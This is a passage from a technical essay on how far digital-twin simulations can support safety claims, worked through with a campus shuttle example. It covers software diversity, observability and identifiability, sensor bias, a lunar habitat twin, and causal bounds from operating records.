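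About half of all the faults occurred in more than one program, although the programmers had not copied from each other and Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot about 180. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true mathematically but not at limited numerical precision. Perhaps some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or perhaps debugging removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. Either explanation should worry a developer whose own engineers build the twin, because the twin might share the system's faults.

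The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had worked for less than a year outside their degrees. However, the version by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of the method criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the criticisms had misstated what they did.

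Knight and Leveson could test independence because their programs failed often enough to count. If two programs each failed once in 100,000 uses, independence would predict a joint failure once in 10 billion, and no laboratory could run enough tests to check. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes more generally that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very high reliability, and that arguments from judgement are too weak to replace them. Extra versions have since become much cheaper to produce. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun using language models to write many versions of a program from one specification. If one model writes them all, the versions share an author, so they are less separate than the programs Knight and Leveson's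 students wrote.

### Safety arguments with two legs

A two-legged argument supports one claim with two lines of evidence, in the hope that one will still support it if the other fails. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood took the idea from the engineering practice of building diverse systems. Littlewood and Wright then worked through one case in detail.

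Littlewood and Wright consider the claim that a safety system fails in fewer than 1 of 1,000 demands, supported by a testing leg and a verification leg. In the testing leg, the system completes thousands of tests without a failure. In the verification leg, engineers prove that the program meets its specification. The tests depend on an oracle, which is whatever decides if an output is correct, and the proof depends on the specification. Littlewood and Wright assume the worst case, in which a wrong oracle never reports a failure and any program passes verification against a wrong specification. A wrong oracle is therefore like a shared error in a twin, because running more tests cannot reveal it.

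Errors in the specification and the oracle are connected, because whoever misunderstands the specification may build the oracle on the same misunderstanding. In one calculation, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong, the system has passed 4,602 tests, and the proof has succeeded. With this evidence, the remaining doubt about the claim is 0.022% if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, but 9.8%, more than 400 times as high, if the oracle is always wrong in those cases.

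With less extreme assumptions, a second leg helps moderately. In another of their examples, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 12%, and the two together leave 4.5%. Multiplying the two doubts, as if the legs were independent, would have given 1.4%.

In one of Littlewood and Wright's results, an expert starts out 99.6% confident in the claim, sees 17,921 tests without a failure, and ends up only 66.8% confident. The expert expected a good system of this kind to fail about 0.4 times in 1,000, or about seven times in that many tests. A perfect record is therefore suspicious, and the expert's probability that the oracle is broken rises from 0.6% to 47%. The shuttle's assessor could reason the same way. If the developer expects a real failure rate of around 0.4 in 1,000 and the twin reports no failures in 100,000 encounters, the most likely explanation is that something is wrong with the twin.

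A second leg can even lower confidence. In another example, testing alone raises confidence to 99.96%, and adding a successful proof lowers it to 96.7%. The example assumes that a correct specification would nearly always have exposed some flaw, so the successful proof makes a wrong specification more likely. Littlewood and Wright chose the numbers to show that this can happen and take no position on whether real experts hold such beliefs.

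Bloomfield and Rushby offer simpler arithmetic for combining legs. If testing gives 95% confidence in a claim and an analysis of the program's code gives 90%, the doubts are 5% and 10%. If the legs are independent, the doubts multiply to 0.5%, leaving 99.5% confidence. But if there is 90% confidence that the legs are diverse and independent enough, overall confidence falls to 89.5%, less than testing gave by itself.

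That last figure seems too low. When one leg repeats the other, their method still allows the higher of the two confidences, 95%. An assessor who is 90% sure the legs are independent, and uses 95% if they are not, would reach about 99%. The lower figure makes sense only if the whole argument fails when the legs are not independent. Their ranges are more useful for a twin than either figure. Two legs of 49% each could give anything from 49%, if they cover the same concerns, to 98%, if they cover entirely different ones.

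### Can a twin tell engineers more than they put into it?

There is a more radical objection to counting a twin as evidence, which says that it cannot add anything at all. It runs as follows:

1. The twin computes its output from data about the shuttle, assumptions that people built in, and random numbers.
2. The random numbers carry no information about the shuttle.
3. The output therefore depends on the shuttle only through the data and the assumptions.
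4. No calculation can increase the information that its inputs carry about something else. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality.
5. The output therefore cannot carry more information about the shuttle than the data and assumptions together do.

If S is the shuttle's true condition, D the data, A the assumptions and T the twin's output, then I(S; T) ≤ I(S; D, A), where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Someone who already knew the data, the assumptions and everything that follows from them would be no more or less confident in the shuttle after seeing the output.

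The argument is valid, but it is easy to read too much into it. It compares the twin's output with the data and the assumptions together, and the assumptions include physics that nobody learned from the shuttle. Suppose the wheel-speed sensor reads 4.75 metres per second when the shuttle is travelling at 5. The energy the brakes must absorb grows with the square of the speed, so they take up about 11% more heat than the logged speed implies. A twin that models this heat will predict lower brake temperatures than those measured, which may lead the engineers to the faulty sensor once they have ruled out an overloaded shuttle. The twin can expose this error in the shuttle's own data because the conservation of energy was established independently of that data.

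Only some parts of a physics model provide independent evidence. The laws of motion have held up under centuries of testing by people with no stake in the shuttle, but the figure for tyre grip may come from the company that sold the tyres. An assessor should trace each part of the twin to its source separately, because a twin that uses well-tested physics can still produce a result that depends on a doubtful number.

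The second reply is that nobody knows everything that follows from the data and assumptions. One document in the shuttle's file may record that a parked van hides pedestrians until the shuttle is 6 metres away, while another implies that the shuttle needs 7 metres to stop. Together they imply a collision, but if no engineer has read both, the team learns this from the simulation. In *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation* (2022), the philosopher of science Wendy Parker describes simulation results as higher-order evidence, meaning evidence that other evidence for a hypothesis exists. People who lack that other evidence can learn something new about the world from the simulation.

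Parker's account implies that a safety case counts the brake measurements twice if it gives full weight both to them and to a favourable twin result that rests on them. The twin still contributes by working out what the measurements imply across thousands of encounters, but its result does not confirm them.

Comparing the twin with new measurements does add new information, but even a good match doesn't prove the twin true. Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994) that nobody can prove a model of a natural system true. Natural systems are open, so some of what affects them is always unknown, and different models can fit the same observations. Agreement with observations can only partially confirm a model, and the confirmation grows with the number and variety of the observations.

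In the terms used above, partial confirmation is a likelihood ratio that is greater than 1 but finite. The twin that had the wrong reaction time and braking force but still gave the correct stopping distance of 7 metres shows how errors can cancel in a comparison. The argument is weaker for a shuttle's brakes than for groundwater or climate, because engineers can repeat a stopping test at will and control most of what affects it, but it applies almost fully to the pedestrians.

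### One driving system in two simulators

If a twin's errors are hard to find from inside, a developer might run the same driving system in a second simulator and see whether the results hold up. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) describes such a test of a pedestrian-warning system for drivers, using two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The researchers kept the scene as simple as possible, with a straight road, one car, one person crossing, and no buildings or shadows. They used a search program to find dangerous scenarios in each simulator, then replayed those scenarios in the other. They called a scenario unsafe if the car hit or nearly hit the pedestrian and the system had failed to detect the person.

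| Scenarios | Number | Unsafe in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) |
| Unsafe in Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) |
| Safe in PreScan | 171 | 38 (22%) |
| Safe in Pro-SiVIC | 164 | 0 |

Both simulators supported only one conclusion about the system's weaknesses, that it does badly when the car travels at 72 kilometres an hour or more. Many of the disagreements arose because the car and the pedestrian moved differently in the two simulators, so a near miss in one was no longer close in the other. Some of the drop was expected because a search for failures in one simulator also finds that simulator's quirks, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary driving.

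The last two rows of the table matter most for a safety case. Pro-SiVIC produced 38 failures in scenarios that had been safe in PreScan, but PreScan produced none in scenarios that had been safe in Pro-SiVIC. The value of adding a second simulator can therefore depend on which one was used first. The study did not include a real car, so it could not establish which simulator was right about the 38 failures.

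Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, asked whether two simulators together, which they called "digital siblings", could predict the results of a third. One sibling, BeamNG, models a car as masses joined by springs, and the other, Udacity, treats it as a rigid body. The researchers tested three lane-keeping systems, each in two versions trained on different images, and multiplied the two simulators' failure probabilities. The combined probabilities correlated with the third simulator's failures better than either sibling's did in four of the six cases. For Chauffeur trained on plain simulated images, the combination's correlation was 0.700, lower than the better sibling's 0.733.

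The third simulator was a digital twin of a model car at one-sixteenth scale. An earlier study had found that steering angles in the twin were statistically indistinguishable from those of the physical car. This gives the comparison some grounding, but all the failures in the experiment were simulated. Two years later, *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) no longer gave the twin a special role and used the same Donkey Car simulator on equal terms with BeamNG and Udacity.

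Sorokin and colleagues' method, MultiSim, runs every candidate road in several simulators during the search and favours roads on which the car fails in all of them. A failure counts as valid if it also occurs in the other simulators. On average, 70% of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 65% for the digital siblings and 47% for a single simulator. Sorokin and colleagues assume that a failure in all three simulators reflects a true defect in the driving system, but they did not check this on a real car.

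Both methods reduce false alarms, which is sensible when engineers have limited time to investigate failures. But the same rule would be dangerous if used to support a safety claim. Biagiola and colleagues call multiplication the conservative way to combine failure probabilities, but it is conservative only about reporting failures. If a car always fails in one simulator and never in the other, the combined failure probability is zero.

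The two independent twins in the earlier table each have a 5% chance of passing an unsafe shuttle. If a failure counts only when both twins show it, the unsafe shuttle passes whenever either twin misses the fault, which happens 9.75% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then at most about 10, half the maximum for one twin. To reach 400, the developer must require the shuttle to pass in both twins and accept more false alarms.

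### When a second simulator is a real check

A second simulator can expose errors only in the parts that differ from the first. Biagiola and colleagues gave both simulators the same roads and made the scenes look alike, and Borg and colleagues used the same warning system and nearly the same scene in both of theirs. Those choices were good for isolating the effect of the simulators, but neither experiment could have revealed a scenario missing from both simulators.

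Disagreement between two simulators is informative once the engineers have ruled out chance. Sorokin and colleagues note that even a single simulator can give different results when it repeats a scenario, so each one needs several runs. If the difference persists, at least one simulator is wrong about something that affects the verdict, and the engineers know which scenario to investigate. Agreement is less informative, and how much less depends on what the two simulators have in common.

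The shuttle's developer can estimate this before buying anything. Suppose the assessor splits the 5% chance that a shared error hides an unsafe shuttle into 3 percentage points for a wrong road-grip figure, 1 for errors in the simulator's physics code and 1 for scenarios nobody thought of. A second simulator with entirely different code but the same grip figure and scenarios can remove only the 1 point for physics code. That leaves 4%, which limits the likelihood ratio to at most 25 and the odds to at most 225 to 1. If the developer instead pays an outside contractor to measure the grip of the campus roads in wet and dry weather, and the survey removes that error completely, 2% remains. The ratio can then reach 50 and the odds 450 to 1 without a second simulator.

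## What can a twin establish about states that no sensor records?

A contractor can survey the grip of the campus roads, but the shuttle has no sensor for the thickness of its brake pads or the weight of its passengers. This is partial observability, in which sensors record only some of the quantities that determine how a system behaves. It is one of the main reasons to build a twin. According to *Constraint Hypergraphs as a Unifying Framework for Digital Twins* (2025), "If all states can be directly measured, then no DT is necessary." A twin calculates the missing quantities from the recorded ones, but nobody has measurements to check those calculations against.

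### When the outputs reveal the state

In control theory, the state of a system is the smallest set of numbers needed now to predict its future behaviour. The outputs are the quantities that sensors measure directly, such as a car's speed. Kalman introduced observability in 1960 in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*. A system is observable if its outputs and known inputs over some period determine its state.

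Linear systems have an exact test. Suppose the state x consists of n numbers, and the system moves in steps:

x(next) = Ax, y = Cx

The matrix A describes how the state changes, and C describes what the sensors measure. If x is the unknown starting state, the first reading is Cx, the next is CAx, and the one after that is CA²x, so each reading gives an equation for x. For a state with n variables, an engineer stacks C, CA and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ into one matrix. The system is observable if and only if this matrix has rank n, meaning n of its rows are linearly independent. Further readings cannot raise the rank, because their equations only combine earlier ones. The textbook chapter *Controllability and Observability* proves the same result for systems that change continuously.

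The shuttle's brakes give a two-state example. Let v be the speed and w the brake wear, from 0 for new pads to 1 for pads that need replacing. In ordinary stops, the shuttle's controller presses harder as the pads wear, so the speed falls by a tenth in each step whatever the wear. The wear itself barely changes during one stop, and the only sensor measures speed:

v(next) = 0.9v, w(next) = w, y = v

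C is the row (1, 0) and CA is the row (0.9, 0). The second row is 0.9 times the first, so the observability matrix has rank 1 and the system is not observable. A year of speed logs from ordinary stops would look the same with new pads and with worn ones. But in an emergency stop, the controller already presses as hard as it can, so worn pads make the stop longer.

If the controller did not compensate, wear would affect the speed. Suppose that v(next) = 0.9v + 0.2w at around 5 metres per second. The rows of the observability matrix are now (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.2), so its rank is 2 and two speed readings are enough to determine w. If the speed goes from 5 to 4.6, then w = (4.6 − 4.5)/0.2 = 0.5. But an error of 0.05 metres per second in the later reading would shift that estimate by 0.25, a quarter of the scale. If the coefficient of w were 0.002 instead of 0.2, the rank would still be 2, but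 the same error would shift the estimate by 25. Even if a state is observable, an assessor still needs to ask how precisely the real sensors can determine it.

In *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, Kalman (1963) proved more generally that records of a linear system's inputs and outputs determine only the part of the system that the inputs can influence and the outputs can reveal. Many different systems may produce the same records, so the records alone cannot identify the actual one. For some systems whose equations change over time, one model that fits the records is stable and another is unstable, so the records cannot even show whether the actual system is stable.

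### Two brakes that fit the same records

The same problem affects fixed properties of a system, such as its mass. A quantity is identifiable if enough data of the available kind could determine its value. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (Alsammani, 2026) explains that engineers can treat a fixed property as an extra state that never changes and apply the rank test to it.

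Suppose the developer builds a faster shuttle that travels at 10 metres per second, and records its speed in full-force stops without passengers. Ignoring reaction time, the deceleration is the brake force divided by the mass, so the speed records determine only that ratio. Two twins can fit every record equally well:

| | Lighter twin | Heavier twin |
|---|---|---|
| Brake force | 10 kN | 15 kN |
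| Mass without passengers | 2,000 kg | 3,000 kg |
| Deceleration without passengers | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| Stopping distance without passengers | 10 m | 10 m |
| Stopping distance with 1,000 kg of extra load | 15.0 m | 13.3 m |

If a pedestrian steps out 14 metres ahead of the loaded shuttle, only the heavier twin stops in time. Let m be the shuttle's mass in kilograms without passengers. Any value of m fits the speed records if the braking force is 5m, and the loaded stopping distance is then 10 × (1 + 1,000/m) metres. The shuttle stops in time only if m is above 2,500, which cannot be determined from the speed records.

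Alsammani distinguishes this structural problem from a practical one. A quantity is structurally non-identifiable if different values of it would produce identical outputs even with perfect, continuous measurements, so more data of the same kind cannot help. A practical problem comes from noise or too few measurements, as with the brake wear that hardly affected the speed, and better data can reduce it. Even with a structural problem, some combinations of quantities remain identifiable, such as the ratio of force to mass, which is all the developer needs to predict stops without passengers.

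### Equifinality

Environmental modellers call a broader version of this problem equifinality. The term has long been used in the study of landforms, where different processes can produce similar hills or valleys. Beven (2005), in *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis*, applies it to the finding that many models and parameter sets fit the same observations acceptably. In *Integrated sensitivity analysis of a macroscale hydrologic model* (2020), more than 3,000 simulations for some river sub-basins fit the measured flow almost as well as the best one.

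The two brake twins fit the data identically, whereas Beven's acceptable models may differ slightly in fit. Errors in the data and the models are too large for anyone to confidently reject the slightly worse ones. The models may also imply different underlying processes. Beven argues that searching for the optimal model conceals this, partly because the apparent optimum can move when the calibration data change.

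Paul and Proistosescu (2026), in *Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models*, tested whether a good fit recovers a model's true parameters. They ran a model of one vertical column of the atmosphere with known values for 31 parameters, treated its output as the observations, and searched for the parameter set that best reproduced them. With 60 days of data, the best match had almost no error in its output, but its parameters were wrong by 0.3 to 0.4 on a normalized scale. If that scale spans each parameter's permitted range, guessing at random would do about as well. Records of up to 120 days did not solve the problem. The parameters were wrong even though the model itself was perfect, which no twin of a real shuttle will be.

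### How updating can hide a fault

Continuous updating can carry a sensor's bias into the twin, although engineers often expect it to keep the twin accurate. At each update, the software compares the sensor reading with the twin's prediction and moves the twin part of the way towards the reading, even if the reading is biased.

Suppose the wheel-speed sensor again reads 5% low, so it shows 4.75 metres per second while the shuttle holds a steady 5. Each update halves the difference between the twin's speed and the sensor reading. The twin starts at the correct speed, 0.25 above the reading. After one update the difference is 0.125, and after five it is less than 0.01, so the twin's speed nearly matches the faulty reading.

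Lugaresi and Vangheluwe describe an anomaly alarm that goes off when observed and calculated behaviour differ by more than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1 metres per second, it would respond to the sudden bias at first and then stop. A slow drift might never set it off. If the reading falls by 0.001 at each update, the twin follows it so closely that the difference settles at 0.002. After 250 updates the sensor is wrong by 0.25, but the difference is still far below the threshold.

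Some methods estimate bias explicitly. *Optimal sequential decision-making for error propagation mitigation in digital twins* (2026) treats slow drift as a separate condition of the twin and corrects it by subtracting an estimated bias from the sensor's reading. Engineers can estimate the bias only if it is observable. An example in *Learning to Bias* (2026) has three states: position, velocity and the bias of the velocity sensor. A second sensor measures position without bias. The rank is 3, equal to the number of states, so the readings determine the bias. If the position sensor shows that the shuttle covered 50 metres in 10 seconds, or 5 metres per second, while the velocity sensor read 4.75, the bias is −0.25 metres per second.

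Without the position sensor, the rank falls to 1, and the readings determine only the sum of velocity and bias. The position sensor also has to actually be independent of the velocity sensor. If the shuttle calculates position from wheel turns, an error in the assumed wheel size affects both sensors, and the twin will find no bias. The rank test cannot detect this shared error because it assumes the sensor equations are correct.

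A physical law can also provide a check. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) uses the fact that people do not appear or vanish at a street junction, except through known places such as building entrances. If counters record 100 people entering a junction and 60 leaving it, 40 must have left by a street without a counter. But each junction has only one such equation, and using it to calculate the missing count leaves none to test the counters. To do both, engineers need another count or a link to other junctions. The method also assumes that nobody had tampered with any sensor during calibration, so a counter that was already compromised could pass as normal.

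### A space habitat with eight unmeasured temperatures

*Bayesian thermal digital twin for a space habitat* (Manikkan, Rhee and colleagues, 2026) shows how these problems combine in a twin of real equipment, Purdue University's laboratory testbed for a lunar habitat. The testbed has ten side panels around an air-filled bladder. The layer of lunar soil that would protect a real habitat exists only in a computer model, and chilled plates on most panels reproduce the cold that would get through it.

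The twin calculates 17 temperatures, nine of which sensors also measure. Four others are temperatures of the bladder behind panels 2, 4, 6 and 8. The last four need not have any physical meaning, because Manikkan and colleagues added them to account for heat flows they could not observe. The researchers fitted the twin to the first 60% of a test record, and it predicted the nine measured temperatures in the other 40% very well. The calculated temperatures behind the four panels looked plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that their accuracy "cannot be independently verified" with those data. The test record checks the unmeasured temperatures only indirectly, through their effect on the measured ones.

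In a later test, the researchers chilled panels 7, 8 and 9 to emulate an impact that removed 87.5% of the soil layer's thickness over them. Panel 8 had no sensor on the bladder behind it. The twin reported damage at 7 and 9 but not at 8, and assigned this incorrect combination a probability above 0.5. It classified eight of the nine panels correctly, or 89%. Manikkan and colleagues count this as a successful detection because, when sensors are missing, they require only one correct finding and no false alarms. That standard is reasonable for alerting a crew, but a crew that relied on the report to plan repairs would leave the damage over panel 8 unrepaired.

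The twin's finding of no damage at panel 8 probably depends heavily on its starting assumptions. The researchers assumed that damage is rare and chose a distribution that gives each panel at most about a 14% chance of damage before any data arrive. If the measurements contain little information about a panel, the twin's estimate stays close to that assumption. The output "no damage at panel 8" does not show whether a sensor measured the panel as warm or the panel had no sensor.

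Manikkan and colleagues also removed sensors one by one in a simulated impact on panels 3, 5 and 7. With a sensor at each of these panels, the twin identified all three as damaged. Without the sensor at panel 5, it identified only 3 and 7, with a probability of 0.74. Without those at 3 and 5, it identified only 7, with a probability of 0.70. With only the temperature of the interior air, it classified the habitat as healthy. The simulated data came from the twin's own equations, so its model was exactly right, but it still missed the damaged panels that had no sensors.

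The force and mass problem has a counterpart in the twin, because one constant, which depends on how much heat the soil layer stores, affects the temperatures in much the same way as damage does. When both were unknown, the researchers could not attribute a temperature drop to damage alone. They therefore fixed this constant and two others by trial and error, choosing values that produced temperature drops like those in the real testbed, and they describe their results as conditional on those values. The twin's estimates of damage at panels 7 and 9 were close to the true values, which supports the chosen constants for this kind of impact, but the same estimates could be wrong if the soil layer had different properties.

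### Choosing sensors and tests

Engineers can use the rank test to compare sensors before buying any. A second wheel-speed sensor on the shuttle would add another row (1, 0) to the matrix and leave the rank at 1, though it might reveal a fault in the first sensor. A brake-pressure gauge would make the wear observable, because the controller applies more pressure when the pads are worn. A weighbridge would measure the faster shuttle's mass, and would need to be very accurate only if the reading was close to 2,500 kilograms.

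Deliberate tests can also expose what ordinary operation hides. In the habitat, the researchers varied the temperature of the chilled plates in a slow wave between −55 and 40 °C, because steady conditions would have revealed little about how heat moves through the structure. The test has to change the right quantity. Braking the empty shuttle half as hard doesn't distinguish the two twins, because both have the same ratio of force to mass and the test halves it in each. But if engineers load the shuttle with 500 kilograms of sandbags and brake at full force, the lighter twin predicts a deceleration of 4.0 m/s² and a stop in 12.5 metres, while the heavier one predicts 4.3 m/s² and 11.7 metres. A track crew can measure that difference in distance. Because the engineers choose when to brake, the test also avoids the problem of unrecorded factors that influence both the action and its outcome.

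*Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (2026) uses the term "visible subspace" for the part of a linear system's state space that an experiment can probe. If this is smaller than the whole state space, the experiment can only partly identify the system. Safety also limits the experiments, and engineers may be least willing to create the conditions that matter most. For example, nobody would damage an occupied habitat to calibrate its twin, and running the shuttle's brakes until they overheat could ruin them.

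A mechanic can remove a wheel and measure the pads directly. This inspection can also serve as a blind test of the twin. If the twin predicts 8 millimetres and the mechanic finds 6, the twin is wrong about a state that no speed log could have checked. The pads keep wearing as the shuttle drives, so the developer has to base the inspection interval on how fast they could wear, without relying on the twin's estimate of that rate. For the habitat, a temporary sensor behind panel 8 would provide the same kind of check.

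### Reporting every model that fits

When no measurement can determine a quantity, the developer can report every model that fits the data. Beven's GLUE method keeps all the models with an acceptable fit and uses them to estimate the uncertainty of a prediction. Suppose the design documents limit the faster shuttle's mass to between 2,000 and 3,000 kilograms. Every mass in that range fits the data, so the twin should predict that the loaded shuttle stops in 13.3 to 15.0 metres. An assessor who doesn't know the mass could accept a claim that it stops within 16 metres, but would have to reject a claim of 14 metres.

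Somebody must still decide which models to try and what counts as an acceptable fit. Beven reports that critics have objected to GLUE's subjective measures of fit. A formal probability calculation does not remove the difficulty either. When Paul and Proistosescu calculated a probability distribution for the parameters instead of choosing the best match, the error for the nine most influential parameters was 0.1 to 0.2. This is lower than the earlier 0.3 to 0.4, although that figure appears to include parameters that hardly affect the output. For some parameters, however, the method gave a narrow range that was far from the true value, and an assessor who saw only that range would have taken it for good evidence.

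The safety case should also show which of the twin's values no sensor measured. *SEAL-DT*, a security framework for digital twins (Varlamis, Zindros and colleagues, 2026), requires a statement of what a twin can observe. It also distinguishes what happened, what the sensors recorded, and what the twin accepted as valid. For the habitat, this would mean listing panel 8 as unmeasured and giving its assumed chance of damage, so that the crew would know to inspect it.

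## Can operating records show that a twin is right about untried actions?

Even with a sensor on every part, operating records contain only the results of actions that somebody took. Suppose the hospital runs campus shuttles with human drivers. Over a year, the drivers braked at full force in 10% of encounters with pedestrians and gently in the other 90%. The developer wants the driverless version to brake at full force every time, and the twin predicts that this will work. In 90% of the recorded encounters, nobody braked at full force, so there is no real result to compare with the prediction.

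Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* that operating records can prove a twin wrong, but cannot prove it right without further assumptions.

### Interventional correctness

Cornish and colleagues call a twin interventionally correct if, for every sequence of actions, it reproduces the distribution of outcomes those actions would really produce. Let X₀ be the first observation of an encounter, and let X(a) be the real observations that would follow a sequence of actions a. Given a first observation x₀ and actions a, the twin produces X̂(x₀, a). It is correct if, for essentially every x₀ and every a, X̂(x₀, a) has the same distribution as X(a) does when X₀ = x₀.

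The definition requires the twin to reproduce how often each outcome would occur, but not to predict individual encounters. If full braking would fail in 1 of 20 encounters that start in a certain way, it must also fail in 1 of 20 simulated encounters that start that way. Matching these rates is enough for choosing between braking policies, but the twin must match them for every action, including those that drivers avoided.

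Theorem 3 in the paper shows that records alone cannot confirm that a twin is right about untried actions. Unless people took a given sequence of actions every time, even unlimited records do not determine what it would have led to without further assumptions. Suppose two campuses differ only in what full braking would have done in the encounters where the driver braked gently. It would have stopped the shuttle on one campus and caused a skid on the other. Drivers on both campuses did the same things with the same results, so the records are identical, but a twin that is right about one campus is wrong about the other. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and it applies equally to simulators that learn from recorded driving.

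### Drivers and doctors who know more than the records

Drivers usually have reasons for braking hard, and some of those reasons also affect the outcome. When the records omit such a reason, the problem is called unmeasured confounding. It would be less of a concern if drivers chose at random when to brake hard.

Cornish and colleagues give the example of brake pads. Hard braking stops a car with new pads but sends one with old pads into a skid. Drivers know how old their pads are and avoid braking hard on old ones, but the records don't include the pads' age. In an invented example for the hospital's fleet, half of the encounters involve new pads. Full braking works in 95% of encounters with new pads and would work in 55% of those with old ones. Drivers with new pads brake fully in a fifth of their encounters, and drivers with old pads never do.

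In the records, full braking then succeeds 95% of the time, but it would succeed only 75% of the time if every shuttle used it in every encounter. A twin that ignores worn pads predicts 95% and matches the records, while a correct twin's prediction of 75% appears to be 20 points too low.

In intensive care, doctors give stronger treatment to sicker patients. *What matters during a hypotensive episode* (Lee, Kothari and colleagues, 2012) examines the records of 3,163 patients who had an episode of low blood pressure. Doctors usually try fluids first and add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, if the fluids fail. The odds of dying in hospital were 2.86 times as high for patients who received vasopressors as for those who did not, and still 2.44 times as high after adjusting for differences between the patients.

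The randomised CLOVERS trial showed no sign of the large harm that the records suggest. *Fluids in sepsis* reports that 14.0% of patients died when doctors restricted fluids and preferred vasopressors, compared with 14.9% when they gave fluids liberally. The trial doesn't directly contradict Lee and colleagues, because it compared two strategies rather than vasopressors with no vasopressors.

More records of the same kind can make a wrong conclusion more likely. In *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care*, Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015) simulated studies of treatments whose true effects they had chosen. In one set of simulations, the treatment did nothing, but patients at high risk of death were about twice as likely to receive it as those at low risk. Even after adjustment for risk with a mediocre severity score, about half of the studies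 with 1,000 patients found statistically significant harm. With 10,000 patients, all of them did, because a larger sample reduces random error but not confounding.

Feedback can also make records misleading. *Equilibrium Causal Digital Twins* (Dadgostari and Nazemi, 2026) describes two systems in which two quantities influence each other. These could be a pedestrian's pace and the shuttle's speed, in standardised units. In the records of both systems, pace rises by 0.5 for each unit of speed. But if the developer sets the speed directly, pace rises by 0.2 per unit in one system and by 0.4 in the other.

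### Bounds that can prove a twin wrong

To certify a twin, an assessor would need a testable statement whose truth guarantees that the twin is correct, and Theorem 3 implies that records alone cannot establish one. Cornish and colleagues therefore look for statements that must be true if the twin is correct, and try to prove those statements false. Proving even one false shows that the twin is not correct and identifies the conditions in which it goes wrong.

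The statements come from bounds that the economist Charles Manski published in 1990. Let the outcome be 1 if the shuttle stops in time and 0 if it doesn't. Let p be the share of encounters in which drivers took the action, and m its success rate in those encounters. In the remaining share, 1 − p, nobody knows what the action would have done. In the worst case it would always have failed, and in the best case it would always have succeeded:

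pm ≤ true success rate ≤ pm + (1 − p)

The interval's width is 1 − p, the share of encounters in which drivers did not take the action. Suppose both kinds of braking succeeded in 95% of the encounters where drivers used them.

| | Full braking | Gentle braking |
|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters (p) | 10% | 90% |
| Success rate when used (m) | 95% | 95% |
| Bounds on the true success rate | 0.095 to 0.995 | 0.855 to 0.955 |
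| Twin predictions ruled out | Below 9.5% or above 99.5% | Below 85.5% or above 95.5% |

For full braking, the interval includes the true rate of 75%, the misleading 95% and almost every other rate, so even a twin that predicts 20% would pass. Because nearly any wrong twin would pass, a pass has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change an assessor's confidence. For gentle braking, the test can rule out some twins, because one that predicts 80% or 97% is certainly wrong, whatever the drivers knew.

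These bounds are far too wide to confirm the shuttle's safety claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000 encounters. Even if gentle braking had never failed in the records, it might have failed in all of the 10% of encounters where drivers did something else, so its failure rate could be as high as 10%, which is 100 times the claimed limit. The bounds could confirm the claim only for an action that drivers took in at least 99.9% of encounters, so they cannot confirm it for an untried action.

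The intervals in the table also assume unlimited data. With 1,000 records and 1,000 twin runs, the paper's exact test at the 5% level allows a margin of about 0.043 for each. The test would not reject a twin that predicts 80% success for gentle braking, because 0.80 + 0.043 is more than 0.855 − 0.043. With 10,000 of each, the margins shrink to about 0.014 and the test rejects the twin.

### Using what happened along the way

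Manski's bounds are often uninformative for long sequences of actions, because few people complete any particular sequence. Cornish and colleagues tighten the bounds by conditioning on what observers recorded during the sequence.

Suppose the developer wants to test a sequence in which the driver brakes gently at first and fully a second later. In 1,000 new encounters, drivers followed this sequence 100 times, so the bounds have a width of 0.9. The developer mainly cares about encounters in which the pedestrian keeps walking after the gentle braking. Drivers braked gently at first in 980 encounters. The pedestrian kept walking in 100 of those, and the driver then braked fully in 90 of those 100.

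In the other 20 encounters, drivers braked fully from the start. These must stay in the calculation because nobody knows whether the pedestrians would have kept walking after gentle braking. A record stays in if it meets the chosen conditions until the driver departs from the sequence. That leaves 120 encounters, and drivers followed the sequence in 90 of them, or 75%. The width between the bounds falls from 0.9 to 0.25. If the shuttle stopped in time in 84 of the 90, the bounds are 84/120 and 114/120, or 0.70 and 0.95.

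The narrower interval covers only encounters in which the pedestrian would keep walking. Cornish and colleagues prove that nobody can tighten their bounds without further assumptions. The conditions also have to be ranges, such as a speed between 3 and 4 metres per second. The researchers prove, in a simplified setting, that the records give no useful bounds for exact values of a continuous quantity.

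### Pulse and the patients with sepsis

Cornish and colleagues applied their method to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body. The real data came from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from one American hospital. They took the first four hours of care for 11,677 patients with sepsis, using 583 patients to choose what to test and the other 11,094 for the tests. They sorted the hourly doses of fluid and of vasopressor into five levels each, which gives 25 possible actions an hour and 390,625 possible sequences over four hours, most of which never occurred in the data.

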